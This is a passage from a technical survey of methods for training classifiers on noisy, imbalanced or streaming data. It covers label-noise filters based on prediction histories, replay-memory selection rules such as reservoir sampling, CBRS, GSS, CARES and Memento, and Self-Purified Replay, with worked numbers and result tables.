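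### Histories of predictions

Jo-SNC's thresholds depend on earlier training, but how it classifies an example depends mostly on the current network. In *Self-Filtering*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2022) instead store the network's predictions for each example from the last three epochs. They drop an example if the prediction matched the label in one of these epochs but not in a later one. They expect predictions for hard but correctly labelled examples to settle as the network improves, while those for mislabelled examples keep fluctuating.

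As printed, the rule fails to remove an example if the network never predicts its given label, because the prediction never changes from right to wrong. Many mislabelled examples behave like this before the network memorises them. Yet with 40% noise, the filter achieved an F-score (which combines purity with the share of correct labels kept) of about 0.97, so the program probably rejects such examples in some other way.

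The filter improved simpler methods more than advanced ones. When Wei and colleagues replaced Co-teaching's small-loss rule with it, accuracy rose by 1.7 to 5.1 points across eight settings. In DivideMix, accuracy rose by up to 1.4 points in six settings and fell very slightly in the other two.

Self-Filtering's main results also depend on loss terms that discourage overconfident predictions. On CIFAR-10 with 40% class-to-class noise, it reached 89.7% accuracy with these terms and 86.1% without them. An earlier method, Me-Momentum, reached 87.5% at the same noise rate. Using the history takes little computation. Training took 2.4 hours, compared with 2.9 for Co-teaching and 4.4 for DivideMix.

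Three epochs are a short history, but Wei and colleagues found that longer ones lowered accuracy because they catch more fluctuations and remove more hard examples. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ChronoSelect*, cover the whole of training by storing averages. They keep four averaged predictions, $m^1$ to $m^4$, for each example. In epoch $t$, the newest one takes in the current prediction $p_t$, and each of the others takes in the next newer average:

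$$m^4_t = \frac{t-3}{t+1}\,m^4_{t-1} + \frac{4}{t+1}\,p_t \qquad m^j_t = \frac{t+1-j}{t+1}\,m^j_{t-1} + \frac{j}{t+1}\,m^{j+1}_{t-1} \quad (j=1,2,3)$$

Late in training, these averages are centred about 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way through the epochs so far. After 100 epochs, even the most recent average is centred about 20 epochs back.

ChronoSelect computes the loss of each average for a lightly and a heavily altered version of the image, and checks whether the loss falls steadily from the oldest average to the newest. Unless it does so for both versions, the example counts as mislabelled, and the networks learn from the image without its label. If both losses fall steadily and the predicted classes for the two versions match at all four stages, the example counts as clean. Examples with steadily falling losses but some mismatched predictions form a "boundary" group, and the networks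 train on them with a loss function that is less sensitive to wrong labels.

Including the boundary group improved accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 20% input-dependent noise. Accuracy was 63.5% without any sorting, 74.6% with the clean group alone, 76.8% with the clean and mislabelled groups, and 80.3% with all three.

One weakness of the rule is that the loss on a wrong label also falls steadily while a network memorises it, so ChronoSelect has to exclude the example before that happens. Wang and colleagues state that prediction errors disturb the memory less and less as training continues. This is true of an error in a single epoch, but if every prediction is off by the same amount, the averages will be too.

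DISC, which also tracks predictions over time, did almost as well as ChronoSelect. With input-dependent noise, ChronoSelect was ahead of DISC by 0.07 to 0.30 points in five of six settings and behind by 0.20 in the other. ChronoSelect beat DivideMix by 21 points on CIFAR-100 with 40% class-to-class noise, but was slightly behind it with 80% symmetric noise.

### Rare classes full of wrong labels

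All these methods work less easily when the data is both noisy and imbalanced. In the imbalanced CIFAR-10 set with 40% symmetric noise, about 30 of the images with the tail label are labelled correctly and 550 are labelled wrongly. Suppose the correct ones score 0.8 on Jo-SNC's scale and the wrong ones are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4. The class average is then 0.23, and a threshold set there keeps about 230 wrong labels along with the 30 correct ones. A separate threshold for the class avoids comparing it with easier classes, but doesn't guarantee that the labels it keeps are correct.

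In 2022, Shenwang Jiang and colleagues proposed using loss curves to distinguish correct tail examples from mislabelled ones. The two can have the same loss at a given moment, but their losses tend to develop differently over training. The method first trains a network on all the data and records every example's loss in each epoch. A second network, CurveNet, then uses a small set of clean, balanced data to learn how to turn these curves into training weights. Such data may be hardest to collect for the classes that need it.

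Yang Lu and colleagues introduced TABASCO in 2023 for data in which wrong labels hide the true class sizes. It separates the examples within each class using two measures, because either one can fail on a tail class. One compares the prediction with the label, and the other is the distance from a class centre in the network's features.

Class-balance-based selection, which Huafeng Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024, is simpler. It selects low-loss examples without letting common classes crowd out rare ones, and uses past predictions to correct the labels of other examples. But class balance alone doesn't indicate how many labels in a class are correct. In the CIFAR-10 example, a filter that kept the best-ranked half of the 580 images with the tail label would keep at least 260 mislabeled ones, even if it ranked every correctly labeled image first.

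### Choosing the same examples again and again

Other methods speed up training by using each example's history to choose part of the data for each epoch. Scores that persist across epochs can be a problem here, because the method may choose the same examples every time. For instance, high-loss selection can keep choosing a mislabelled example until the network memorises its label.

Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection*, call the general problem "sample monopoly". Suppose each epoch uses $K$ of $N$ examples, and example $i$ appears in a share $\pi_i$ of the epochs. The average gradient is then

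$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\pi_i}{K}\,\nabla \ell_i$$

This generally matches the gradient of the full data set only if every example appears equally often, with $\pi_i = K/N$. Otherwise, Zhou and colleagues warn, noisy or hard examples can dominate training.

Their remedy subtracts $\lambda \log(1+u_i)$ from an example's score, where $u_i$ counts how often the program has already chosen it. If the original scores differ by at most $\Delta$, example $i$ can no longer outrank example $j$ once

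$$1+u_i \geq (1+u_j)\,e^{\Delta/\lambda}$$

The limit depends strongly on $\lambda$. The left side can grow to about 2.7 times $1+u_j$ if $\lambda$ equals $\Delta$, and to 20 times $1+u_j$ if $\lambda$ is a third of $\Delta$.

On CIFAR-100, the full method reached 79.1%, the same as training on all the data. Without the penalty, it reached 76.4%. Zhou and colleagues also tried the penalty alone, which picks the examples used least so far. This plain rotation was a strong baseline, reaching 78.1%, compared with 76.8% and 77.1% for their two measures of an example's content when each was used alone.

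Rotation limits the harm from wrong labels but doesn't remove them. If every example appears equally often, the share of wrong labels in training equals the noise rate.

Gan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sample Hardness*, present a related method, LeDAS. It keeps a running average of each example's loss and of the change in that loss, then scores the example by how high the loss is and whether it is falling or rising. A small network adjusts the weights of these signals during training. LeDAS then multiplies the score by a staleness bonus:

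$$B = 1 + \lambda\left(1 - e^{-\nu/\tau}\right)$$

Here $\nu$ is the number of rounds since the program last chose the example, and $\tau$ sets how quickly the bonus grows. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\tau = 5$, the bonus is 32% after five rounds and never exceeds 50%, so the program may never again choose an example with a very low score.

The bonus had a modest effect. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, removing it lowered accuracy by 0.2 points when LeDAS used 30% of the data per round, 1.0 point at 50% and 0.2 points at 70%. Most of the gain over a version without loss signals came from the loss level alone. At 50%, accuracy was 42.8% without loss signals, 48.0% with only the loss level and 49.1% with all three signals.

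LeDAS also did well with 20% label noise, reaching 45.6% with 30% of the data, compared with 36.1% for a new random selection in each epoch. But for this test Gan and colleagues added a signal for how well each image matched its label's text, so the result doesn't show that loss histories or the staleness bonus protect against wrong labels.

### A reproducible score that brought no gain

Scheduling training by an example's history makes sense only if that history reflects the example itself rather than chance events in one training run. Daga and Ramu (2026) tested this in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* and found that histories are fairly reproducible, but using them to schedule training brought no measurable benefit.

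They fine-tuned two networks, ResNet-18 and DeiT-Small, on 2,064 retinal scans in seven classes of very unequal size and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. After each epoch, they recorded which training images the network classified correctly. A lapse means that the network misclassified an image it had previously classified correctly, which is unrelated to forgetting old tasks when learning new ones.

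Daga and Ramu fitted the curve $e^{-\lambda t}$ to each image's record, so a larger $\lambda$ means faster decay. The rank correlation of $\lambda$ was 0.37 to 0.59 between runs of the same network on the same training images, but only 0.19 to 0.30 between the two networks. The loss after five epochs also predicted $\lambda$ in a different run, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.43.

The curve was a poor description because it can only represent images that lapse without recovering, and fewer than 1% of the images did so. $\lambda$ therefore mainly indicates whether an image ever lapsed.

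An earlier version of the study reported that the records were not reproducible. Its program matched images by their position in the training set, but the runs contained different images in a different order. This error gave correlations of 0.002 to 0.137, and matching the same images raised them to between 0.35 and 0.53.

The researchers then used $\lambda$ to decide how often to show each image. If an image last appeared $g$ epochs ago, its urgency is $u = 1 - e^{-\lambda g}$, and the program draws it with probability proportional to $e^{u/T}$. Since $u$ lies between 0 and 1, the most urgent image is at most $e^{1/T}$ times as likely to be drawn as the least urgent one. Setting $T = 1$ therefore changes little, so they also tried lower values. The table shows accuracy on the retinal scans.

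| Sampling | Largest ratio of probabilities | ResNet-18 | DeiT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 91.3% | 91.8% |
| By urgency, $T=1$ | 2.7 | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| By urgency, $T=0.5$ | 7.4 | 91.1% | 90.5% |
| By urgency, $T=0.3$ | 28 | 91.7% | 92.1% |
| By urgency, $T=0.3$, updated during training | 28 | 90.8% | 90.5% |

Across both data sets, Daga and Ramu made 48 comparisons between uniform sampling and alternatives, including schedules that favoured easy or hard images first. None showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. The largest effects were drops in accuracy. For example, favouring easy images lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on the bird images by three points. When they compared predictions for individual test images, five of 48 comparisons were significant, and all five favoured uniform sampling.

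This is strong evidence against a large benefit but not against a small one, because with three runs per schedule the tests could reliably detect only differences of about four points or more. The networks also started from pretrained weights. The study did not test added label noise, so its results are not evidence against using histories to drop wrong labels.

Daga and Ramu suggest that the networks had little to gain from extra repetition. Images with at least one lapse had a 47% to 70% chance of recovering in the next epoch. Rotation may have helped Zhou and colleagues and, to a lesser extent, Gan and colleagues because their programs left many examples out of each round, and rotation brought them back. In Daga and Ramu's experiments, every image remained available throughout.

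### What a single pass rules out

As published, none of these methods can run on a one-pass stream.

| Method | What it keeps | Why it needs repeated passes |
|---|---|---|
| DivideMix | Losses of all examples | Evaluates the whole data set before each epoch |
| Jo-SNC | Thresholds per class, recent image features | Updates thresholds once per epoch, over many epochs |
| Self-Filtering | Last three predictions per example | Compares predictions from different epochs |
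| ChronoSelect | Four averaged predictions per image version | Looks for a trend over many epochs |
| CurveNet | Loss curve per example | Records a full training run before weighting |
| Usage penalty | Number of times chosen | Chooses from the whole data set each epoch |
| LeDAS | Running loss, its change, last round chosen | Evaluates the whole data set each round |

TABASCO and class-balance-based selection also rely on repeated training over a fixed data set. A program could still build histories for the few examples it stores and replays.

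Jo-SNC's class thresholds would be the easiest part to adapt, because a program could update a running average after every batch without seeing any example twice. The thresholds start at zero, so the filter would accept the first examples of a new class and then compare later ones with that class's own average instead of with familiar classes. This could keep the filter from shutting out new classes, as the small-loss rule may do. However, the filter would also accept the first wrongly labelled examples, and Sun and colleagues tested the thresholds only over many epochs.

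## Choosing which examples to keep in a bounded memory

A program that makes a single pass through a stream has to decide whether to store each example as it arrives. Once the replay memory is full, the program has to discard an old example to store a new one.

### Reservoir sampling

Reservoir sampling makes both choices at random. For a memory with $m$ places, it works as follows:

1. Store the first $m$ examples, one in each place.
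2. When example $i$ arrives, draw a random whole number from 1 to $i$.
3. If the number is at most $m$, put the new example in the place with that number and discard the old one. Otherwise, discard the new example.

Example $i$ therefore enters the memory with probability $m/i$. When a later example $j$ arrives, the program overwrites any given place with probability $1/j$, so a stored example survives that step with probability $(j-1)/j$. The probability that example $i$ is still in the memory after $n$ examples is

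$$\frac{m}{i}\cdot\frac{i}{i+1}\cdot\frac{i+1}{i+2}\cdots\frac{n-1}{n} = \frac{m}{n}$$

The first $m$ examples always enter the memory, and their probabilities of staying there at each step from $m+1$ onwards also multiply to $m/n$. Every example therefore has the same chance of ending up in the memory, whatever the order of the stream, and the method doesn't require the stream's length in advance.

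Suppose the memory has 500 places and the stream has 50,000 examples, so each example has a 1% chance of being kept. A class that makes up 1% of the stream will fill 5 places on average, but about one time in eight it will get two or fewer. The memory also copies the stream's noise rate. If 20% of the labels are wrong, about 100 of the 500 stored examples will be mislabelled. *Imbalanced Continual Learning with Partitioning Reservoir Sampling* (2020) identifies copying the stream's distribution as a serious weakness of the method when a few classes dominate the stream.

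### Equal places for every class

Class-balancing reservoir sampling, or CBRS, corrects the skew between classes. Chrysakis and Moens (2020), in *Online Continual Learning from Imbalanced Data*, call a class "full" if it is, or has ever been, the largest class in the memory. Once the memory has no free places, CBRS treats a new example in one of two ways:

- If its class is not full, store it and discard a random example of the class that is currently the largest.
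- If its class is full, let it replace a random stored example of the same class with probability $m_c/n_c$, where $m_c$ is the number of stored examples of that class and $n_c$ the number seen so far.

The second case is reservoir sampling within a single class, so the stored examples remain a fair sample of that class. In the stream of 50,000, with ten classes, the rare class would get about 50 places instead of 5. Chrysakis and Moens also proved that CBRS keeps every example of a class that has fewer examples than its equal share of places.

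*Rethinking Experience Replay* (2020) describes a simpler variant, which accepts new examples at the same rate as reservoir sampling but always discards from the most common class. If the rare class is spread evenly through the stream, the memory stores about 28 of its examples and doesn't have to discard any. This is better than 5, but examples that arrive late are still unlikely to be stored.

*D-CBRS* (Findik and Pourkamali-Anaraki, 2022) tested class-balancing reservoir sampling (CBRS) on versions of the MNIST digits in which some classes kept all their images and others as few as 1%. With a memory of 500 images, accuracy was 82.8% with CBRS and 66.9% with ordinary reservoir sampling. The paper then merged the ten digits at random into broader classes, so that a rare digit could share a class with a common one. With five merged classes, CBRS had a smaller lead, reaching 75.2% against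 66.3% for reservoir sampling. With three, it did slightly worse than reservoir sampling (72.7% against 73.7%), because it chooses at random within a class and so keeps few images of the rare digit. The paper's own method, D-CBRS, groups the images of each class into clusters and discards from the largest cluster. It reached 79.7% with five classes and 80.6% with three.

CBRS can only balance the labels it receives, so it is less useful when many of them are wrong. With 40% symmetric noise in the stream of 50,000, about 300 images of the rare class would keep their label and about 2,200 images of other classes would acquire it. Reservoir sampling would store about 3 of the correctly labelled images and 22 of the mislabelled ones. CBRS would store about 6 and 44, twice as many of each, so 88% of the examples with the rare label would still be mislabelled.

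### Storing diverse gradients

Aljundi, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient based sample selection for online continual learning*, proposed an early alternative, GSS, that needs no class counts. It starts from the requirement that a training step on a new example should not raise the loss on any earlier one. If $g$ is the gradient of the new example and $g_i$ that of an earlier one, this means approximately that

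$$g \cdot g_i \geq 0 \quad \text{for every earlier example } i$$

A memory can represent only some of these conditions. Two examples whose gradients point in nearly the same direction impose nearly the same condition, so storing both wastes a place. GSS therefore looks for the set of examples $M$ whose gradients differ most in direction, by minimising the sum of their cosine similarities:

$$\sum_{i,j \in M} \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|}$$

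Solving this exactly takes too much computation for a large memory. A faster version compares each new example's gradient with those of about ten random stored examples and gives the new example a score $c$, which is 1 plus the highest cosine similarity. A new example can enter a full memory only if $c$ is below 1, which means that its gradient points away from all the sampled ones. The program then draws a stored example at random, favouring those with high scores, and replaces it with probability $c_{\text{old}}/(c_{\text{old}}+c)$. If the old score is 1.5 and the new one is 0.6, the chance of replacement is 71%.

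Aljundi and colleagues tested GSS on five imbalanced MNIST streams. Each had 2,000 images from one pair of digits and 200 from each of the other four pairs, and the memory held up to 300 images. Average accuracy was 69.1% with reservoir sampling and 78.0% with the faster version of GSS. The result helped establish that the retention rule matters, but it comes from small networks and simple images. It also may not carry over to other streams. When Chrysakis and Moens ran GSS on a different imbalanced MNIST stream, the classes in its memory were nearly as imbalanced as those in the stream.

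The derivation of GSS assumes no outliers. On a noisy stream, GSS would probably collect mislabeled examples, because their gradients often point away from those of other examples.

### CARES: coverage within each class

Gradients and losses change as the network learns, so a rule that uses them has to keep recomputing them. Shanbhag, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *CARES*, avoid this by leaving the network out of the decision. Their method compares images using a second network, trained beforehand on ImageNet and never updated, that turns each image into a list of features. CARES rebuilds the memory at the end of each task:

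1. During the task, collect a temporary pool of new examples by reservoir sampling. In the main tests, the pool was twice the size of the memory.
2. Combine the pool with the old memory and compute the features $z_i$ of every image, scaled to length 1.
3. Divide the places about equally among the classes.
4. Within each class, add one example at a time, each time choosing the one that most increases the coverage $F$ of the selected set $S$:

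$$F(S) = \sum_{i} \max_{j \in S} \left[ s_j \max(0,\, z_i \cdot z_j) \right]$$

The formula matches every candidate $i$ with the selected example that represents it best. An example is valuable if it resembles many candidates that the set does not yet cover. The factor $s_j$ is a density score:

$$s_j = e^{-(r_j-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

Here $r_j$ is the distance from example $j$ to one of its near neighbours, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these distances. An image at the average distance scores 1, and an image two standard deviations above the average scores 0.14. Images in very crowded regions, where many candidates are nearly identical, also get lower scores.

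The main tests split CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet into 20 tasks each. The memory could hold as many examples as the dataset had classes, which was 100 for CIFAR-100 and 200 for Tiny-ImageNet. During testing, the network received each image's task label, so it had to choose among only five classes for CIFAR-100 and ten for Tiny-ImageNet. The table compares CARES with random storage and with BCSR, the strongest earlier method, which chooses examples by solving a nested optimisation problem. Forgetting is in percentage points.

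| Stream | Accuracy: random | BCSR | CARES | Forgetting: random | BCSR | CARES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, balanced | 59.0% | 61.6% | 61.5% | 7.4 | 5.1 | 11.1 |
| CIFAR-100, imbalanced | 44.7% | 47.3% | 54.9% | 3.3 | 2.2 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100, wrong labels | 58.8% | 60.7% | 62.1% | 8.7 | 5.9 | 11.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, balanced | 42.1% | 44.1% | 49.5% | 12.9 | 10.6 | 9.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, imbalanced | 37.1% | 38.6% | 42.9% | 8.3 | 7.0 | 10.4 |
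| Tiny-ImageNet, wrong labels | 37.1% | 40.7% | 49.4% | 9.9 | 5.5 | 7.8 |

CARES has the highest accuracy on every stream except balanced CIFAR-100, where it ties with BCSR. But it forgets more than BCSR on five of the six streams, and more than random storage on four. A network that learns a task well has more accuracy to lose. On the imbalanced CIFAR-100 stream, the average best accuracy, calculated by adding forgetting to final accuracy, is roughly 63% with CARES and 50% with BCSR. CARES was therefore already ahead before any forgetting, and its lead did not come from preserving old knowledge better.

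Much of the gain under imbalance comes from giving each class an equal number of places in memory. When Shanbhag and colleagues did this and filled the places at random, accuracy on the imbalanced CIFAR-100 stream was 52.9%, more than five points above BCSR. Choosing examples by coverage instead added only another two points. The density score made no clear difference on this stream, and accuracy without it was 55.1%.

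The results with wrong labels are mixed evidence for CARES. On CIFAR-100, random storage lost almost nothing to the noise, so that stream was not a demanding test. On Tiny-ImageNet, random storage lost five points, while CARES lost none. But Tiny-ImageNet uses images from ImageNet, so the feature network had probably already learned these classes from correct labels. A hospital or factory may not have a feature network that suits its data so well.

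In a harder test, the network had to choose among all the classes seen so far. With a memory of 200 examples, CARES was slightly behind an earlier gradient-based method, GCR, on CIFAR-10 (40.3% against 42.3%) and CIFAR-100. With 2,000 examples, it was ahead on both. The CIFAR-10 results varied by several points between runs. On Tiny-ImageNet, a full run with CARES was 2.3 times faster than with GCR and 6.8 times faster than with BCSR.

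### PEAKS: a fixed budget and no second thoughts

*PEAKS* (Gurbuz, Zheng and Dovrolis, 2025) studies a related problem, in which a program builds a training set of fixed size from a stream and keeps every example it selects. The program first trains on a small random set, then alternates between selecting new examples and training on them together with older ones.

PEAKS scores an example with the label $y$ as

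$$\text{score} = \frac{2\,(1-p_y)\, z_y}{c_y}$$

where $p_y$ is the predicted probability of the label, $z_y$ is its logit and $c_y$ is the number of examples already selected from that class. The first factor is the prediction error. The logit measures how closely the image's features match the network's learned pattern for the class. Dividing by $c_y$ helps classes with few selected examples. In the main experiments, the program kept an example if its score was in the top 20% of recent scores.

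The product is highest for examples that are hard but still typical of their class. Suppose a hairless cat has a predicted "cat" probability of 15% and a "cat" logit of 3. Its score before division by the class count is 5.1. A dog mislabelled "cat", with a "cat" probability of 2% and a logit of 0.5, scores about 1.0 despite its larger error. A clear cat with a probability of 95% and a logit of 6 scores 0.6.

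The table shows test accuracy after fine-tuning a pretrained network. "Medium similarity" means selecting images that are neither very close to the class pattern nor very far from it.

| Data set and budget | Random | Highest error | Medium similarity | PEAKS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10,000 images | 79.4% | 82.5% | 74.9% | 82.7% |
| Food-101, 10,000 images | 69.2% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 72.9% |
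| Food-101N, 10,000 images | 55.8% | 44.7% | 62.0% | 62.2% |
| WebVision, 100,000 images | 50.1% | 41.5% | 54.8% | 59.0% |

Selecting the examples with the largest errors beats random selection on CIFAR-100, which has few wrong labels, but is far worse than random on Food-101N and WebVision, which have many. On WebVision, random selection needed about four times as much data to match PEAKS. On Food-101N, the simpler rule of selecting examples with medium similarity did almost as well as PEAKS. PEAKS also gained much less when the network had no pretraining, probably because an untrained network's scores are unreliable.

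Gurbuz and colleagues assume that the source never changes, and permanent selection suits only that case. The program cannot store examples of a class that first appears after its memory is full, and it cannot remove a mislabelled example once it has stored it.

### SCIL: queues filled by predicted class

All the rules above use the label that arrives with each example, but in many industrial streams no labels arrive. Li, Malialis and Polycarpou (2026) address this case in *Resilient Class-Incremental Learning* with SCIL, which starts from a small labelled set and then stores each new example under the class that the network predicts.

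Each class has its own fixed-size queue, in which a new example replaces the oldest. The majority class, such as normal operation of a machine, has 1,000 places, and each rare class has 30. Normal readings therefore cannot push out the rare faults, however many arrive. Because the queues hold only recent examples, they also follow gradual changes in the data.

To detect new classes, SCIL uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. If the reconstruction error exceeds a limit taken from the queue of the predicted class, SCIL puts the example in a separate queue. When that queue reaches 30 examples, SCIL declares a new class and trains a new model.

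Prediction errors can put mislabelled examples into the memory. Suppose 2% of 10,000 readings are faults, and the network recognises all of them but also mistakes 2% of the normal readings for faults. It then puts 200 real faults and 196 normal readings into the fault queue, so about half of the 30 stored examples are wrong at any time. On MNIST, misclassified zeros entered the queue for the digit 2. SCIL tries to remove such errors from the rare classes by keeping only examples near the centre of each queue, but it does so only when a new class appears, because frequent filtering could also remove examples that reflect a real change.

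The tests of SCIL used nine streams, at least eight of which changed over time. Each method's score was the geometric mean of its accuracy on the separate classes, which is zero if the method misses any class entirely. SCIL had the highest average score on six streams. On a stream of forest data it scored 0.91, compared with 0.66 for the same model without updates. It scored lower than a simpler outlier detector on two artificial streams, and lower than another on MNIST (0.92 against 0.95). These comparisons cover the whole system, so they don't show how much the queues contribute.

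### Memento: nine months of live video

The experiments so far used prepared data sets. *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (Dietmüller, Jacob and Vanbever, 2024) tested a retention rule on real traffic from Puffer, a research project that streams live television and randomly assigns viewers to different control algorithms. These algorithms choose the picture quality of each short chunk of video. Playback can stall if a chunk takes longer to arrive than expected, so one of the algorithms, Fugu, uses a neural network to predict the transfer time.

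Puffer's researchers retrained this network every day on a million random examples from the previous two weeks. Over almost 900 days, this reduced stalling by only about 4% compared with a version left unchanged since February 2019. Dietmüller and colleagues suspected that random selection limited the improvement, because most video sessions are alike and the rare difficult ones hardly appear in the training set.

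Their system, Memento, also keeps a million examples, but it discards those that have many similar ones in the memory:

1. Sort the old and new examples by actual and predicted transfer time, and group them into batches of 256.
2. Measure how much the batches differ in their actual times and, separately, in their predicted times.
3. Estimate the density around each batch from its distances $d$ to the others. With $N$ batches and $h = 0.1$, the density is

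$$\rho(b) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,N} \sum_{b'} e^{-d(b,b')^2/(2h^2)}$$

4. Take the lower of the two densities, so that a batch counts as rare if it is unusual in either respect.
5. Discard one batch at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\rho(b)/T}$, then update the densities and repeat until the rest fit.

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly density affects which batch Memento discards. At the default of 0.01, a batch with a density of 0.30 is about 150 times as likely to be discarded as one with 0.25. Rare batches are therefore less likely to be discarded, but they still can be. At a temperature of zero, Memento always discards the densest batch. It retrains the network only when the memory's coverage of the data has increased enough. It can process four million examples in 48 seconds on one processor core.

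The deployment ran for 292 days, from October 2022 to July 2023, and collected about 10.8 years of viewing time for each version of Memento. Video stalled 0.20% of the time for viewers with the default version and 0.24% for those with the version that was never retrained, a reduction of 14% when calculated from the unrounded figures. Picture quality fell by only about 0.1%. The system retrained the network seven times, including four times in the first eight days.

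This is strong evidence by the field's standards, because viewers were assigned at random and the study measured what they experienced. The result still varied a lot from day to day. Dietmüller and colleagues also report that Memento reduced stalling 3.5 times as much as daily random retraining. That comparison is weaker, because Puffer stopped the daily version 17 days after the deployment began, so most of the data for the two versions come from different periods.

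Memento improved the worst predictions but made typical ones slightly worse, because each rare example it keeps takes the place of a common one. The version with a temperature of zero favored rare examples even more. It reduced stalling by about the same amount, but picture quality fell by 4.4%, and it retrained 14 times. Its memory kept filling with ever rarer examples, which the researchers attribute to noise that it never discarded. In an earlier deployment, a similar version eventually ruined average performance.

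The team replayed three more six-month periods of Puffer data to compare other rules. Keeping high-loss examples gave at best about half of Memento's improvement on the worst predictions, and the benefit vanished with a slightly different temperature. Keeping examples on which several networks disagreed worked better than Memento at first, but its benefit later fell to less than a third of Memento's.

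In simulated data-centre traffic, Memento also adapted faster than random sampling when new types of traffic appeared. Reservoir sampling accepts each new example with probability $m/i$, so the memory takes in new examples more slowly as the stream goes on.

### Rare examples or outliers

Storage raises the same difficulty as memorisation, because an isolated example may represent a rare kind or be a mistake. Suppose that a stream of 50,000 examples contains 500 correctly labelled examples of rare kinds and 2,500 examples with wrong labels, and that both groups look equally isolated. If a rule filled a 500-place memory with isolated examples, about 83% of the stored examples would have wrong labels, compared with about 5% under reservoir sampling.

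The risk of keeping outliers depends on how a rule defines coverage. GSS, and Memento at a temperature of zero, favour examples that differ from the rest of the memory, as outliers always do. CARES favours examples that represent many others. If a class has 60 images of one kind, 39 of another and one outlier, CARES fills the first two places from the two large groups, because the outlier represents only itself. This is probably why choosing by coverage helped on mislabelled CIFAR-100 even without the density score (61.4%, compared with 59.4% for random choice within classes). For the same reason, CARES passes over a rare kind that has only one image.

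Rare kinds of traffic recur in a stream, while a chance error is unlikely to recur in the same form, which gives another way to tell them apart. If Memento discards a rare batch, similar ones may arrive later and take its place. Random discarding also limits the buildup of noise. If five noisy batches arrive each day and each stored one has a 1% chance per day of being discarded, their number levels off at about 500, in a memory with about 3,900 places. Without any discarding, there would be 1,460 after 292 days.

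Puffer's labels are measured transfer times, so the deployment did not test annotators' errors. If annotators repeatedly confuse the same two classes, the mislabeled examples will recur just as rare kinds of example do, and a density-based rule will keep storing them.

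## Keeping wrong labels out of the memory

A wrong label that enters the replay memory can mislead the network at every replay. Kim and colleagues split the MNIST digits into five tasks and used reservoir sampling to fill a memory of 300 examples. Final accuracy fell from 58.6% with 20% symmetric label noise to 41.8% with 40% and 27.2% with 60%.

A filter in front of the memory admits some wrong labels and rejects some correct ones. If the noise rate is $\eta$, and the filter admits a share $a$ of the correct examples and a share $b$ of the wrong ones, the wrong share of what it admits is

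$$\frac{\eta b}{\eta b + (1-\eta)a}$$

Suppose 40% of the labels are wrong, and the filter admits 90% of the correctly labelled examples and 20% of the wrongly labelled ones. Out of 1,000 examples, 540 correct and 80 wrong ones pass, so about 13% of the admitted labels are wrong. The network has usually learned a tail class less well, so the filter might admit only 30% of that class's correct examples while still admitting 20% of the wrong ones. Then 180 correct and 80 wrong ones pass per 1,000, and about 31% of the admitted labels are wrong. If the memory holds 50 examples per class, about 15 of the tail class's labels are wrong instead of 6.

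Even this is optimistic, because a tail label can have a much higher noise rate than the whole set. In the imbalanced CIFAR-10 set with 40% symmetric noise, 30 tail examples are labeled correctly and 550 wrongly. The same filter would admit 9 of the correct examples and 110 of the wrong ones, so 92% of the admitted tail examples would be wrong.

High purity is easy to reach for common classes, because the formula depends only on the noise rate and the ratio of $b$ to $a$. If a very strict filter admits 10% of the correct examples and 0.5% of the wrong ones, only 3% of the examples it admits are wrong. From a stream of 50,000 it still admits 3,000 correct examples, six times as many as a 500-place memory can hold. But these are mostly the easiest members of each class, and the filter rejects the unusual ones that the network most needs to rehearse, so higher purity makes the memory less diverse.

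### Self-Purified Replay

Ordinary noise filters do little for a small memory. When Kim and colleagues combined reservoir sampling with JoCoR on CIFAR-10 at 40% symmetric noise, accuracy rose only from 18.5% to 18.6%. They suggest that such methods need a large data set to tell correct labels from wrong ones. Their own method, Self-Purified Replay, judges examples without using the classifier's loss:

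1. Collect new examples in a temporary buffer with as many places as the memory (500 for CIFAR-10).
2. When the buffer is full, train a separate network on its images without their labels.
3. For each label, compare the features of all the images that carry it, and score each image by how well it fits in with the rest.
4. Move the images that fit in well to the memory. If the memory is full, discard the examples least likely to be correct.
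5. Train the main network on the images in the buffer and the memory, again without labels, and empty the buffer.
6. To classify new images, copy the main network, add an output layer and train the copy on the labelled examples in the memory.

Steps 2 and 5 use self-supervised learning. The program makes two altered versions of each photograph, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours. It trains the network to produce similar features for the two versions and different features for different photographs. Wrong labels cannot affect this training, because the loss does not use labels.

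The score in step 3 is called eigenvector centrality. For image $v$ it is

$$c_v = \frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_u a_{v,u}\, c_u$$

where $a_{v,u}$ is the cosine similarity between the features of images $v$ and $u$, with negative values set to zero, and $\lambda$ is a constant. An image scores highly if it resembles other images that score highly. Suppose five photographs carry the label "cat". Four show cats and have a similarity of 0.8 to one another, while the fifth shows a dog and has a similarity of 0.2 to each cat. The dog's score is then about a third of a cat's.

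The program fits two curves to the scores, one for correct labels and one for wrong ones. To weaken the influence of chance resemblances, it repeats the calculation on five random versions of the graph, keeping each link with a probability equal to the similarity, and averages the results. On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, the filter removed 54.5% of the noise without this averaging and 70.5% with it. AUM, an earlier detector that follows each example during training, removed 24%. If "removed" means a proportional fall in the noise rate, about 12% of the labels in the memory were still wrong after filtering with averaging.

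Kim and colleagues also tested the filter and the label-free training separately.

| Data and noise | Reservoir sampling | Filter only | Label-free training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 19.6% | 36.5% | 40.1% | 43.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | 18.5% | 35.7% | 31.4% | 43.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric | 16.8% | 32.5% | 22.4% | 40.0% |
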